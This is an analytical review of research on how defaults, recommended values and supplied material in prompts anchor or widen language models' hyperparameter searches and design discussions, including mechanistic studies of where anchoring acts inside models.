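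These results all depend on one dataset, "vehicle". Without it, the seven models tie at about 91.5%, and TPE's advantage over Haiku on test data falls from 1.18 points to a statistically insignificant 0.20. On the other seven datasets, the default was already close to the best that any method found, so staying near it barely hurt performance.

### Default or prior

Rodrigues and colleagues attribute the failure on "vehicle" to the model's prior, because Haiku kept proposing reasonable-looking configurations. Their experiment can't establish this, because the shared default is itself a reasonable-looking configuration. Its 100 trees and minimum leaf size of 1 are the standard settings in scikit-learn, the library most people use for such classifiers, and Haiku's training data must have included a lot of code with those settings. Haiku could have stayed near them because they were in the prompt,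 because it would have suggested them anyway, or because they had the best score so far.

The much longer searches in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* have the same ambiguity. The paper compared nine methods for tuning a small language model, all starting from a default with a loss of about 0.991. Qwen3.5-27B, choosing values for 14 hyperparameters, lowered the loss to only 0.9904 over an average of 289 trials, while TPE reached 0.9768. With each hyperparameter's range scaled to length 1, Qwen's proposals had an average standard deviation of 0.035, compared with 0.196 for TPE and 0.273 for random search.

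Qwen was asked to be "creative but principled", and it had some reason for caution because the prompt warned that large configurations could run out of memory and crash. Only 1% of its trials crashed, compared with 56% for random search. But TPE searched much more widely than Qwen, and only 11% of its trials crashed.

A variant that rewrote the training code did better, with a loss of 0.9814 using Qwen and 0.9770 using Claude Opus 4.6. The code in its prompt contained the current value of every hyperparameter, so the models could have anchored on those values. But this variant could change anything in the program, so it may have lowered the loss while leaving most of those values alone.

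Separating the effect of the default from that of the model's prior requires a case where the two differ. The closest is Li's fine-tuning task, where Opus 4.6 raised the default learning rate at least tenfold. Most of the improvement came in the first round, which added 3.9 to 4.5 percentage points of accuracy, so Opus quickly moved away from a default that was probably below its prior. Haiku stayed near a default that probably matched its prior. This suggests that the prior matters more than the number in the prompt, but the evidence is weak because the models and tasks were different and neither study varied the default.

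A search can also narrow when it starts from several values rather than a single default. *GRIMIP* (2026) describes a system that configures software for mixed-integer programming, which is optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each search started with five configurations. In 100 searches, later proposals moved closer to the best configuration found so far, especially after a large improvement. This looks more like greedy search, which stays near the best result so far, than attachment to a first value. However, the language model wasn't solely responsible for the narrowing, because a statistical rule chose which of its candidates to evaluate.

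Rodrigues and colleagues could separate the explanations by starting some runs of their experiment from an unusual forest that scores equally well, perhaps 400 trees with a much larger minimum leaf size. If Haiku's proposals returned to about 100 trees, the prior would be the likely cause. If they stayed around 400, the cause would be the default or its score. Displaying a worse score for the same forest in other runs could distinguish between those two. Runs with no default would show how far Haiku explores by itself.

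### Starting from a bad default

One study changed the default, but only once and for a different purpose. In *LLMZERO*, Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a system that tunes the reinforcement learning used late in a language model's training. The first run uses a default configuration. A language model then reads the training curves, diagnoses problems and proposes new settings. The next run can start over or continue from a saved copy of the partly trained model, so the runs form a tree.

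The system can make the kind of joint change that the two-setting example requires. On each of four tasks, the most valuable change altered at least three hyperparameters together. For a set of music theory questions, the model first tightened several settings at once, and validation accuracy fell from 70.0% to 67.2%. It then identified training as too restricted and loosened several settings together, which raised accuracy to 83.0%.

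Fang and colleagues also considered whether hints in the prompt could explain the settings their system chose. The prompt contained a human-written guide to the hyperparameters, which included suggestions to increase the maximum response length if answers were being cut off, and to increase the KL coefficient only under certain conditions. (The KL coefficient penalises a model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself.) There was no suggestion to decrease either setting. In the best strategies, response length never went down, which is consistent with the hint, but the KL coefficient went both up and down on three of the four tasks. The researchers conclude that the hints don't account for the pattern, and note that other groups had also lengthened responses in stages in earlier work.

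That check is reasonable but limited. The KL hint covers only when to raise the coefficient, so a model that lowers it hasn't ignored the hint. Stronger evidence is that, on a task about searching scientific papers, the model raised the coefficient three times in response to noisy updates and a plateau, although the guide recommended raising it only if a spike in drift coincided with a collapse in reward. The model clearly didn't base its choices on the hint alone, but the researchers didn't remove or reverse the hint, which they would have to do to measure how much influence it had.

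The guide also gave directions rather than values. The numbers in the prompt came from the previous configuration, and the best strategies on all four tasks were developed from the default run. Their learning rates stayed between 0.00001 and 0.0001, around the default of 0.00005. They could have stayed in this range because of the default, because of the model's prior, or because the best values are there.

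For the poor-default test, Fang and colleagues set the initial KL coefficient to 0.01, ten times its usual value, in a smaller version of the music task. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the settings. To guard against bad starts, the system forced a fresh run if too few had begun from scratch, and hid the saved copies from Opus. The best configuration descended from one of these fresh starts and scored 56.1% on the test questions, compared with 51.5% for the best configuration that descended from the original run.

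Fang and colleagues say the safeguard raised performance from 51.5% to 56.1%. But both figures come from branches of one search, and a search without fresh starts would have had more trials for the original branch. The test also had only 200 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and chance could easily produce a gap of 4.6 points. The full system scored 61.5% with its usual default.

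It is also unclear whether the fresh starts escaped the influence of the number or only that of the earlier training. A run that continues from a saved copy inherits weights trained under the bad setting, and its prompt also contains the number. Starting from scratch removes the weights but apparently not the number, since the prompt template includes the previous configuration. Over several iterations, Opus corrected the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.005 and then to 0.002. Anchoring would lead a model to move only partway from a supplied number, but a careful engineer who wasn't sure how far to go might do the same.

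The best strategy for the paper-searching task started at 0.001 and rose in stages to 0.01, so 0.01 isn't always a bad value. Whether recommending it is correct depends on the task, the model being trained and how far training has progressed.

### The experiment that is missing

A proper test would keep the task, the model and the budget fixed and change only what the prompt recommends. The physical problems that Redko and colleagues used would suit it well, because the researcher knows the two hidden constants, k and b, and the prompts recommend no value, so one added sentence could supply the recommendation. In the table's hypothetical example, k can be anything from 1 to 10 and its true value is 7, but 5 fits the data best if b stays at some default.

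| Recommendation for k | What a comparison with no recommendation would show |
|---|---|
| None | – |
| 7, the correct value | Whether good advice narrows the search, and whether that does any harm |
| 5, correct only with b at its default | Whether advice that was right for another configuration traps the search |
| 2, a wrong value | How quickly the results override bad advice |
| Between 5 and 9, a range containing the correct value | Whether a range guides the search with less narrowing than a single number |

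The third row describes the opening example. It may be the most common case in practice, because engineers usually tune a setting with everything else at its current value and then pass on the result.

In every condition, the software should evaluate the same few configurations before the model proposes any. Otherwise, a model given a recommended value would probably try it first, and its history would then differ from those in the other conditions. If the model later preferred that value, the cause could be either the recommendation or the value's score.

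The researcher would need to measure both coverage and final loss. A model correctly told that k is 7 should search less widely along k and, ideally, use the trials it saves to explore b. Measuring coverage separately for each constant would show whether it does. If proposals also clustered along b, the recommendation would have narrowed the search along a constant it gave no information about. The researcher should also report the final loss separately, because a combined score like that of Chen and colleagues can hide a search that starts well and then stalls.

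Language models are also inconsistent, so each condition needs many runs. When Naphade and colleagues repeatedly asked small models for a learning rate using an identical prompt, the answers varied widely. Suppose the coverage of individual runs has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 points at the usual significance level. The number of runs needed in each condition is

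n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (10 / 5)² ≈ 63.

Five conditions would need about 315 searches. That would take a lot of compute if every trial meant training a neural network, but on the physical problems a trial only requires evaluating a formula, so almost all of the compute would go to generating the model's proposals.

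## When supplied guidance narrows a search and when it widens it

A recommendation can narrow a model's search or widen it, depending on what the model would do without one. If the model would consider many options, a recommendation may draw it towards one of them. If it would settle on one option out of habit, recommending a different one may get it to consider both. In *When Context Hurts*, Saranyan Vigraham found both effects in software design experiments that changed what the prompt supplied and kept the task the same.

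### Ten software designs

Vigraham gave ten design tasks to teams of five copies of Claude Sonnet 4, each with its own personality. The copies worked in parallel, and a final step combined their work. Some teams got only the task, while others also got one of six kinds of material, usually taken from an earlier team's work on the same task. Twenty teams attempted each task under each condition. Including a follow-up experiment, the study had more than 2,700 runs.

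Coverage here means the share of known trade-offs that a team discussed, where a trade-off is a decision with more than one defensible answer:

coverage = trade-offs discussed / trade-offs on the list for that task.

The lists had five to ten entries. Another copy of Claude read the record of each team's deliberation and had to give evidence for every trade-off it marked as discussed.

One task was a rate limiter, which caps how many requests a user can send in a given time. Teams without material had an average coverage of 0.033, or 4 of 120 possible discussions (six trade-offs for each of 20 teams). Nearly all of them built the standard algorithm, a token bucket, and considered nothing else. With a transcript of an earlier team's deliberation, coverage rose to 0.592, or 71 of 120. But for a Kubernetes operator, a program that manages an application across a cluster of machines, a transcript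 lowered coverage from 0.475 to 0.256.

The table shows the change in coverage for each kind of material, compared with teams that had none.

| Supplied material | Rate limiter | Average of the other nine tasks | Tasks where coverage fell, out of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | +0.558 | −0.115 | 9 |
| Finished code | +0.333 | −0.078 | 9 |
| Design document | +0.158 | −0.073 | 9 |
| List of trade-offs | +0.175 | −0.003 | 5 |
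| List of rejected options | +0.667 | +0.003 | 3 |
| Irrelevant document | +0.358 | +0.020 | 4 |

Finished code narrowed the discussion on all nine of the other tasks, and the drop was statistically significant on four. Vigraham calls code the strongest anchor because it presents a complete solution that agents can adopt without debate. Transcripts, however, lowered coverage more on average. This narrowing isn't necessarily bad, since a team with working code may have little reason to reopen every decision. The study didn't measure the quality of the designs.

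The list of rejected options did the least harm of the materials from earlier teams, and it helped most on the rate limiter. Such a list names alternatives without recommending any.

On some tasks, coverage was higher with an irrelevant technical document than with any relevant material. For a machine-learning training pipeline, coverage was 0.444 with the irrelevant document, 0.356 with nothing and 0.231 with a transcript. The gain over nothing wasn't statistically significant, so there is better support for the finding that the transcript reduced coverage. But the irrelevant document had a large and significant effect on the rate limiter, which its content can't explain. One possible cause is the sentence that introduced the material, which told the team that a previous team had worked on the problem. That sentence may have prompted some discussion by itself, and teams without material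 presumably didn't see it.

### How much depends on the rate limiter

For each task, Vigraham compared the benefit of the most helpful material with the coverage teams reached unaided. The correlation was −0.82, which suggests that material helps most where teams explore least on their own. The paper therefore recommends running a trial without guidance before deciding whether to supply any.

Part of a correlation like this can come from arithmetic. Let A be a task's coverage without material and B its coverage with material. The benefit is B − A, so A appears in both of the quantities being compared. Any team that happens to score low without material will appear to benefit more. In the extreme case, where A and B are unrelated and vary equally, with variance σ², the correlation is

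(0 − σ²) / (σ × σ√2) = −1/√2 ≈ −0.71.

The distortion is smaller if the tasks really differ in A. The rate limiter clearly differs, but the other nine tasks are much closer together, with coverage from 0.281 to 0.540 and a standard deviation of about 0.08. Chance can move a score by that much. When Vigraham repeated the unaided runs for one task, an LRU cache (a store that discards the least recently used items), coverage was 0.440 instead of 0.540. All six materials had averaged between 0.46 and 0.57 on this task. Five of them seem to narrow the discussion when compared with 0.540, but all six seem to widen it when compared with 0.440.

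The correlation also depends largely on the rate limiter, which lies far from the other tasks. Without it, the correlation weakens from −0.82 to −0.23. Across all nine tasks, the correlation is −0.37 using the average benefit of all six materials and −0.29 using transcripts alone. Neither is statistically significant, because with nine points a correlation has to be beyond about −0.67.

The scoring of the rate limiter task is also somewhat doubtful. It was the only task whose list of trade-offs Vigraham had to revise, because the original labels didn't match the words the agents used. If the new labels came from earlier teams' discussions, teams that read those discussions would be more likely to match them. That could inflate the benefit of a transcript, though not the benefit of the irrelevant document.

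The evidence is weak for a general rule linking how many trade-offs teams consider unaided to how much supplied material helps them. There is better evidence that transcripts, code and design documents tended to narrow discussion on tasks where teams already considered a fair number of trade-offs, and that every kind of material widened it on one task where teams considered almost none.

### Telling a team what is usual

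The follow-up experiment more closely resembles supplying a recommended value. Vigraham took two of the tasks and varied how strongly the prompt pushed one approach. For a scheduler that distributes jobs among machines, the mildest version only mentioned that most implementations use a central coordinator. The table shows coverage when the prompt contained no other material.

| Prompt | Job scheduler | LRU cache |
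|---|---|---|
| Leaves the approach open | 0.275 | 0.440 |
| Mentions the usual approach | 0.195 | 0.420 |
| Tells the team to follow it | 0.125 | 0.370 |
| Supplies code to extend | 0.105 | 0.440 |

Merely mentioning the usual approach cut the scheduler teams' coverage by 29%. The cache teams' coverage barely changed, perhaps because the recommended approach leaves some questions in the cache task open.

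This experiment also tested whether material helps whenever coverage is low. When given code to extend, the scheduler teams explored nearly as little as the rate limiter teams had. Yet a list of rejected options lowered their coverage by 0.025, and a transcript lowered it by 0.055. Across all eight versions of the two tasks, the correlation between unaided coverage and benefit was only −0.07.

Vigraham's explanation is that supplied material can dislodge a habit from training but can't override an instruction. That is plausible, and a team told to use a particular design is arguably right not to debate alternatives. But the rate limiter is the only clear example of the habit, so the contrast again depends on one task.

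### From designs to numbers

These anchors are designs, so some of the results may not apply to numbers. A transcript contains several options and arguments for each, whereas a recommended learning rate of 0.0003 is one value with no reasons. Coverage also measures what a team discussed rather than what it tried. A team could discuss five algorithms and build the same one every time, and an LLM optimiser that did this would be searching narrowly.

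What can carry over is the idea that a supplied value adds a second place to look. Suppose a model's own proposals for a learning rate have an average of m and a standard deviation of s, on a base-10 logarithmic scale. The prompt then recommends r. The model takes a share a of its proposals from around r, with a standard deviation of t, and makes the rest as before. The variance of all its proposals is

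(1 − a)s² + at² + a(1 − a)(r − m)².

The last term is the extra spread from having two centres. The recommendation widens the search if

(1 − a)(r − m)² > s² − t².

The table applies this to two models, one that always proposes nearly the same value and one whose proposals vary widely. In both cases, the recommendation is ten times the model's usual value (r − m = 1) and t = 0.1.

| Share of proposals near the recommendation | Standard deviation, habitual model (s = 0.1) | Standard deviation, wide-ranging model (s = 0.8) |
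|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

At 90%, the same recommendation triples the spread of one search and halves that of the other. If a model fully adopts the recommendation, the search can only be as wide as t. A recommendation close to the model's own preference (r ≈ m), such as the standard default of 100 trees, barely adds a second centre, so it can do little to widen the search.

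The calculation shows how a number could produce a reversal like the one between the rate limiter and the Kubernetes operator, but it doesn't show that numbers actually have this effect. A greater spread also isn't always useful. The habitual model in the table still tests only two small regions, and the second is worth testing only if the recommendation is reasonably good.

### Accurate, partial and misleading knowledge

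Numerical search provides a cleaner test of the effect of guidance quality. Han, Lee and Lee (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, looked for the battery design that stores the most energy for its volume, adjusting seven variables such as the thickness and porosity of the electrodes. An accurate simulator scored each design, and a simpler one that needed less computation gave a rough figure. The simpler simulator leaves out how ions move through the electrolyte, and its rankings were almost unrelated to the accurate simulator's.

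The language model had a small role. It read an expert's description of what the cheap simulator omits, then compared 24 pairs of designs and judged which one needed the larger upward correction. It could also decline to answer. A statistical method turned these judgments into a correction k(x) for every design x, which entered the prediction

accurate score = ρ₁ × cheap score + ρ₂ × k(x) + remaining error.

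The accurate simulations determined the weights ρ₁ and ρ₂. A form of Bayesian optimisation then chose the next design to simulate. Each search started with seven accurate simulations and added eight more.

Han and colleagues tested four descriptions with each of four language models, running 20 searches per combination. They measured regret, the gap between the best design found so far and the best in the whole study, averaged over the search. The table compares this regret with that of the same method without a language model.

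| Description given to the model | Change in regret |
|---|---|
| Accurate, with the conditions that enlarge the error | 45% lower |
| Accurate but general | About 20% higher |
| Deliberately reversed | About 20% higher |
| None, with all variable names hidden | No change |

The description accounted for 92.8% of the variation between the 16 combinations, and the choice of language model for 1.9%. These percentages depend on what the researchers chose to compare. The descriptions ranged from accurate to deliberately false, while the four models were all recent GPT models from OpenAI. Including a much weaker model would probably have increased the share due to model choice. Even among these four, the benefit of the accurate description ranged from 24% to 61%.

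In the last row of the table, the variable names were hidden, so the models couldn't use their own knowledge of batteries, and they declined all 96 comparisons. With the names visible, they might have relied on their training instead of declining, so this row isn't quite a test of what a model does unaided.

The weight ρ₂ limited the harm from bad advice. If the simulations don't support the correction, ρ₂ stays near zero. If every comparison is backwards, k(x) changes sign, and a negative ρ₂ changes it back. But one weight can't fix a correction that is right for some designs and wrong for others. This may be why the general description did about as badly as the reversed one, although most of the individual losses were not statistically significant. A plain LLM optimiser has no such weight, so it relies on the language model to discount advice that contradicts the scores.

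The study shows that accurate knowledge made the search faster, but it doesn't show that it led to a better design. After one new simulation, 80% of the searches with the best-performing model had reached 850 watt-hours per litre, compared with 10% of those without it. By the end, both methods averaged about 860. Han and colleagues didn't measure coverage, so the gain in speed could have come from a narrower search in the right place or from a better choice among distant designs.

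### A prior that doesn't match the problem

In the battery study, the wrong information was in the prompt, but a model's training can also mislead it. Lei and Cooper (2026) tested both cases in *Elicitation Matters*. They gave language models a few points from a hidden function and asked for its value elsewhere. The prompt named the correct type of function (for example, quadratic or sinusoidal), named a wrong type, or said the type was unknown. Predictions improved when the prompt named the correct type and got worse when it named a wrong one, even though the observed points were the same.

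More detailed descriptions tended to make larger models such as GPT-4o less uncertain in their predictions, but sometimes made GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B more uncertain. In a search that uses the upper-confidence-bound rule, a hint that lowers a model's uncertainty can reduce exploration even if it doesn't mention any particular configuration.

Lei and Cooper's search experiment used Branin, a standard test function that appears in many textbooks and papers, and a version of it with the best points moved. The prompt called each one an unknown function, and the researchers ran no searches with the wrong names. They chose starting points for the altered version whose values resembled those of the original, so GPT-4o could mistake it for Branin. GPT-4o's predictions led to better results than a standard statistical model's on the original, but this advantage disappeared on the altered version.

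Here, a prior that had been useful stopped helping when the function was altered. Correct guidance about the new location would presumably have helped more on the altered function than on the original, where the model already had a good idea of where to look, but the experiment didn't include such guidance.

### General and specific guidance

The battery study also suggests that guidance can be accurate but too vague to help. The general description stated that the faster simulator simplifies how ions move, and that this matters more at high current and low temperature. It suggested using the difference between two of that simulator's outputs as a rough guide, but gave no rules for individual variables.

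The accurate description listed five specific conditions. Han and colleagues deleted them one at a time and reran the searches. The full description had an advantage of 24.8 watt-hours per litre, averaged over the search. Deleting the line about thick electrodes and separators reduced that advantage by 13.8. Deleting a line that covered only separator thickness reduced it by just 1.0, probably because the other line already included that condition. All five shortened descriptions still did better than searching without a language model, so incomplete guidance was useful as long as what remained was specific.

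In a milder case, Lei and Cooper found that telling a model only that a function was nonlinear neither improved nor worsened its predictions much.

Specific guidance is harder to supply when a system has many settings. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) planned a study of this problem in *Beyond the Prompt*. Earlier work had found that starting configurations proposed by a language model led to top results on all tasks with fewer than 6 settings and on half of those with 6 to 11, but often did worse than random choices on tasks with more than 11.

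*What Should an LLM Know?* (2026), by the same two researchers, covers 49 tasks such as configuring databases and compilers. Each search evaluated 24 configurations. Four were random, gpt-oss-120b proposed four more, and a classical method usually chose the other 16. The table shows how often each approach was in the top statistical group, which several approaches could share.

| Knowledge given to the model | Fewer than 6 settings (15 tasks) | 6 to 11 settings (17 tasks) | More than 11 settings (17 tasks) |
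|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the task and examples | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Passages from documentation | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| Rules the model wrote itself | 10 | 14 | 12 |
| The same kind of rules, with each proposal checked against them | 13 | 15 | 16 |
| No language model | 10 | 13 | 11 |

Documentation became less useful as the number of settings grew. Srinivasan and Menzies suggest that general passages rarely explain how a dozen settings work together. With so few tasks, the difference between 12 of 15 and 9 of 17 could also be chance. The decline didn't recur in the new study for the model without extra knowledge, but that study judged the final configuration, and the 16 classical evaluations could have made up for poor proposals.

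Rules helped only when the model checked each proposal against them and revised any that broke them. Without that step, it often wrote sensible rules and then violated them, so text in a prompt doesn't always constrain a search as much as its content suggests. But checking also gave the model four more chances to improve its proposals, and the researchers didn't test revision without rules, so the extra attempts may explain some of the gain.

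In a smaller part of the study, nine human specialists reviewed the model's rules for eight tasks. They accepted 47 of 61, amended 8, rejected 1 and were unsure about 5. The approach was in the top group on seven of the eight tasks, but so was the classical method without a language model.

The largest of these tasks simulates an aerospace software project and has 23 settings. Its specialist confirmed only two rules. With those rules, the model's median distance from an ideal result was 0.114, compared with 0.124 without extra knowledge and 0.123 for the classical method. The two rules left most of the settings free, whereas a seed configuration would have supplied a value for all 23.

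## What a supplied number changes inside the model

The evidence so far compares prompts with printed answers. Before printing an answer, a language model computes how likely every possible answer is, and a single answer shows little about those probabilities. If a recommended learning rate of 0.0003 makes all distant values less likely, repeated requests will produce a narrower range of proposals. The recommendation might instead shift the whole range without shrinking it, in which case any narrowing must have another cause.

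### From scores to probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a few digits. For each token in its vocabulary it computes a score, called a logit, and then converts the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ).

The software either draws a token at random using these probabilities or always takes the most likely one. The probability of a number that needs several tokens is the product of the tokens' probabilities, so researchers usually add their logarithms.

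In this example, a model chooses how many layers a network should have, and its only options are 2, 6 and 10. The logits below are invented. The expected value is the average of the options, weighted by their probabilities. In the last row, it is 0.09 × 2 + 0.24 × 6 + 0.67 × 10 ≈ 8.3.

| Prompt | Logits for 2, 6 and 10 | Probabilities | Expected value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 1, 2, 1 | 21%, 58%, 21% | 6.0 | 2.6 |
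| Recommends 6 | 1, 4, 1 | 5%, 91%, 5% | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| Recommends 10 | 1, 2, 3 | 9%, 24%, 67% | 8.3 | 2.6 |

Recommending 10 moves the centre of the model's answers but leaves their spread unchanged. Recommending 6 narrows the spread without moving the centre, so software that always takes the most likely answer would print 6 with or without the recommendation. The change shows up only in repeated draws, where the number of answers other than 6 would fall from about eight in twenty to about two.

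### Probabilities for 101 answers

Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, computed probabilities like these for six small open models, the largest being Llama-2-7B. The prompts repeated the wheel of fortune experiment and adapted it to other groups of United Nations members, such as Asian countries. Valencia-Clavijo calculated the log-probability of every answer from 0% to 100%, rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1, and took the expected value.

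Six models each received five adapted questions with two pairs of anchors per question, for a total of 60 comparisons. The anchors in each pair were 55 points apart. In 58 comparisons, the expected value was higher after the higher anchor. With anchors of 10 and 65, the median shift across the models was 7.2 percentage points, compared with 20 in the original experiment on people.

The original question about African countries served as a positive control, a case where a working method should find an effect. All six models shifted in the expected direction, by 4.9 points in GPT-2 and 62.8 in Llama-2. Valencia-Clavijo left this question out of the totals because it may have been in the models' training data. Llama-2's shift was also oddly larger than the distance between the anchors, because nearly all its probability was on 0% after the anchor of 10.

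Valencia-Clavijo analyses the centres of these distributions, but the published intervals also allow a rough estimate of their spread. Each interval covers the middle 95% of the averages of 100 simulated answers, so

width of interval ≈ 2 × 1.96 × standard deviation / √100 ≈ 0.39 × standard deviation.

The table applies this to the question about Asian countries.

| Model | Expected value after 10 | Expected value after 65 | Estimated standard deviation after 10 | Estimated standard deviation after 65 |
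|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 40 | 53 | 32 | 28 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 47 | 56 | 36 | 32 |
| Falcon-RW-1B | 43 | 60 | 33 | 24 |
| Gemma-2B | 36 | 51 | 30 | 29 |
| Phi-2 | 42 | 54 | 31 | 25 |
| Llama-2-7B | 40 | 65 | 41 | 6 |

Choosing among the 101 answers at random would give a standard deviation of 29. The five smaller models' answers were therefore spread about as widely as random guesses, and the higher anchor shifted the centre of each model's distribution without narrowing it much. By contrast, almost every answer drawn from Llama-2 after the anchor 65 would have been close to 65.

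The study has no prompts without an anchor, so this apparent narrowing could mean either that the anchor of 65 concentrated Llama-2's answers or that the anchor of 10 scattered them. The pattern also varied by model, with Llama-2's spread smaller after the higher anchor in nine of its ten comparisons and Phi-2's usually larger.

The rescaling is another weakness. A model might assign only 1% of its probability to percentages and most of the rest to words that start a sentence. The method would treat that 1% as the whole distribution.

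### Dividing the credit between parts of a prompt

Valencia-Clavijo also estimated how much the anchor contributes to each answer's log-probability, using the Banzhaf value, a measure from the mathematics of voting. This value is the average change in log-probability from adding the anchor to each combination of the other parts of the prompt. Suppose a prompt has two fields, a question and an anchor, and the log-probability of answering "65%" is as follows.

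| Fields in the prompt | Log-probability of "65%" |
|---|---|
| Neither | −7 |
| Question only | −5 |
| Anchor only | −4 |
| Both | −3 |

Adding the anchor raises the log-probability by 3 without the question and by 2 with it. The Banzhaf value is the average, 2.5, which multiplies the probability by e^2.5 ≈ 12. The real prompts had four fields, so the average covered the eight combinations of the other three. Valencia-Clavijo then averaged the result over all 101 answers and compared the high anchor with the low one.

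GPT-Neo's expected value rose with the anchor in all ten comparisons, but the anchor's average contribution fell in eight of them. Valencia-Clavijo takes this to mean that behaviour and attribution capture different aspects of a model's sensitivity.

Averaging over all the answers could produce such disagreements by itself. Suppose an anchor adds 1 to the log-probability of every answer above 50% and subtracts 1 from that of every answer below. The expected value rises, but the average contribution is zero. If the anchor instead adds 1 to every log-probability, the average contribution is 1, but the rescaled distribution doesn't change. The attribution figures are therefore weak evidence of whether an anchor pulls answers towards itself, and they don't measure spread.

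### Copying internal states from one run to another

A different method looks inside the model. Language models process a prompt through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Attention modules move information between tokens, while feed-forward modules work on each token separately. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another to see which of them affect the answer. Huang and colleagues used three runs:

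1. In the clean run, the model processes the full prompt and the researchers save every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to important tokens, including the anchor and the subject of the question. This changes the probabilities of the next token.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but copy back one saved activation, such as the anchor's at layer 5.

If the copied activation matters, the probabilities should move back towards those of the clean run. The researchers measured the distance between two distributions P and Q with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P log(P/Q), which is 0 when they are identical. A state's importance is

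divergence of corrupted run from clean run − divergence of restored run from clean run.

If noise produces a divergence of 0.8 and restoring one activation cuts it to 0.3, that activation has an importance of 0.5.

They applied this to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, using ten SynAnchors questions they had already classed as anchored. In the comparison questions, the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the middle layers. The subject of the final question mattered at least as much. The model's own one-word reply had almost no importance. If the reply has so little effect, the model won't adjust its estimate to agree with it, which may explain why so few questions had a negative anchoring index.

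Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow, by which they mean that it acts in the model's early layers, not that it is weak or easy to remove. The effect may also continue into later layers. Once attention has copied information from the anchor to later tokens, restoring the anchor's own activation does little, although the model is still using that information elsewhere. The researchers also didn't trace any questions without anchors, so they can't tell whether the pattern is specific to anchoring or common to any relevant word.

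A model can also represent a supplied number clearly in its early layers without the number strongly influencing its answer. Shalankin (2026), in *Don't Look at the Numbers*, printed text such as "Rate this image as 8/10" on street photographs and asked models that accept images to rate the photographs' visual appeal. In five models, a simple classifier could identify the printed number from the activations with roughly 95% accuracy or better by layers 4 to 12. The number's influence differed far more between models, accounting for 18% to 63% of the variation in ratings.

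A sixth model, Qwen3-VL-8B, gave all 700 photographs the printed rating when that rating was 2, 4, 6 or 8. The wording was an instruction, so the model may have just obeyed it, but its answers no longer depended on the photograph. The equivalent in a search would be an optimiser that proposes the recommended learning rate regardless of the scores.

### Tracing the connections

In the most detailed internal study, *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman looked for the connections that carry an anchor's influence. They converted 100 estimation questions to multiple choice, each with nine lettered options that included the true value, a low anchor and a high anchor. Each anchored prompt began with a slot machine landing on one of the two anchors. A control prompt replaced the number with a string of Xs of the same token length, which provided the unanchored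 comparison that Valencia-Clavijo's study lacked.

The lettered options reduce each answer to one token, which gives every option a single logit. The researchers could then summarise the competition between the truth and the anchor as

m = logit of correct option − logit of anchor option.

When m falls by 1, the odds of the correct option against the anchor shrink by a factor of e ≈ 2.7. The average fall ranged from 0.12 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with low anchors to 7.10 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with high anchors. A fall of 7.10 shrinks the odds by a factor of about 1,200.

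To find where this change came from, they treated each model as a network. Its nodes are attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and its edges are the connections that pass one node's output to another. Patching every edge separately would take too long, so they estimated each one's effect from how much its activation changed and how sensitive m was to that change. They then kept the top-ranked edges as they were in the control run, gave everything else its anchored values, and calculated

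share recovered = (m with these edges kept − m anchored) / (m control − m anchored).

For example, if m is 4 in the control run and 2 in the anchored run, and keeping 5% of the edges gives an m of 3.8, those edges recover 90% of the gap. For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with high anchors, 5% of the edges recovered almost all of the gap.

The researchers repeated this with different numbers of edges and averaged the share recovered. Ranking edges gave averages of 0.84 to 0.97, compared with 0.36 to 0.71 for ranking whole nodes and 0.25 to 0.33 for random edges. Edges probably did better than nodes because one attention head sends its output to many places. It might pass the anchor to one later component and details of the sentence to another, and keeping the whole head keeps both. Ranking edges also worked better than ranking nodes in earlier work on other tasks, so the advantage isn't specific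 to anchoring.

The models processed low and high anchors through much the same connections, with about two thirds of the top 5% of edges shared. When the researchers used the edges found with one anchor to undo the effect of the other, the average share recovered stayed above 0.93. These models therefore seem to have one route for the slot machine's number, whether it is high or low. It is unknown whether a sensible recommendation takes the same route. If it did, blocking the route to remove a bias would also remove useful evidence.

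Transfer between base models and their instruction-tuned versions was less reliable, even though each pair shared nearly as many edges. With 5% of the edges and low anchors, the base Qwen model's own ranking recovered 92% of the gap, while the ranking from its instruction-tuned version recovered 29%. This fits the earlier finding that post-training affects anchoring, but results with so few edges are erratic. For the instruction-tuned Llama model tested with low anchors, the ranking found with low anchors recovered 41% of the gap, while the ranking found with high anchors recovered 81%.

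In both versions of Llama that the study tested, the important connections were mostly in the earlier layers, which agrees with Huang and colleagues' patching results on the instruction-tuned version. In Qwen they were in the middle and later layers, so the reliance on early layers may be a feature of Llama rather than of anchoring in general.

### Whether anyone has measured the spread

None of these studies reports the spread of a model's answers both with and without an anchor. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman come closest, because they compared whole distributions using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. In the example with three layer counts, recommending 6 gives a distance of 0.33 and recommending 10 gives 0.45. The measure detects narrowing that the expected value misses, but it can't distinguish narrowing from a shift.

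High anchors raised the instruction-tuned Llama model's expected value by only 2.3% of the range of options, yet the total variation distance was 0.16. These figures don't show whether the anchor concentrated the probabilities around their old centre or scattered them. Opposite shifts on different questions could also have cancelled out in the 2.3% figure, since only 65 of the 100 questions moved in the predicted direction.

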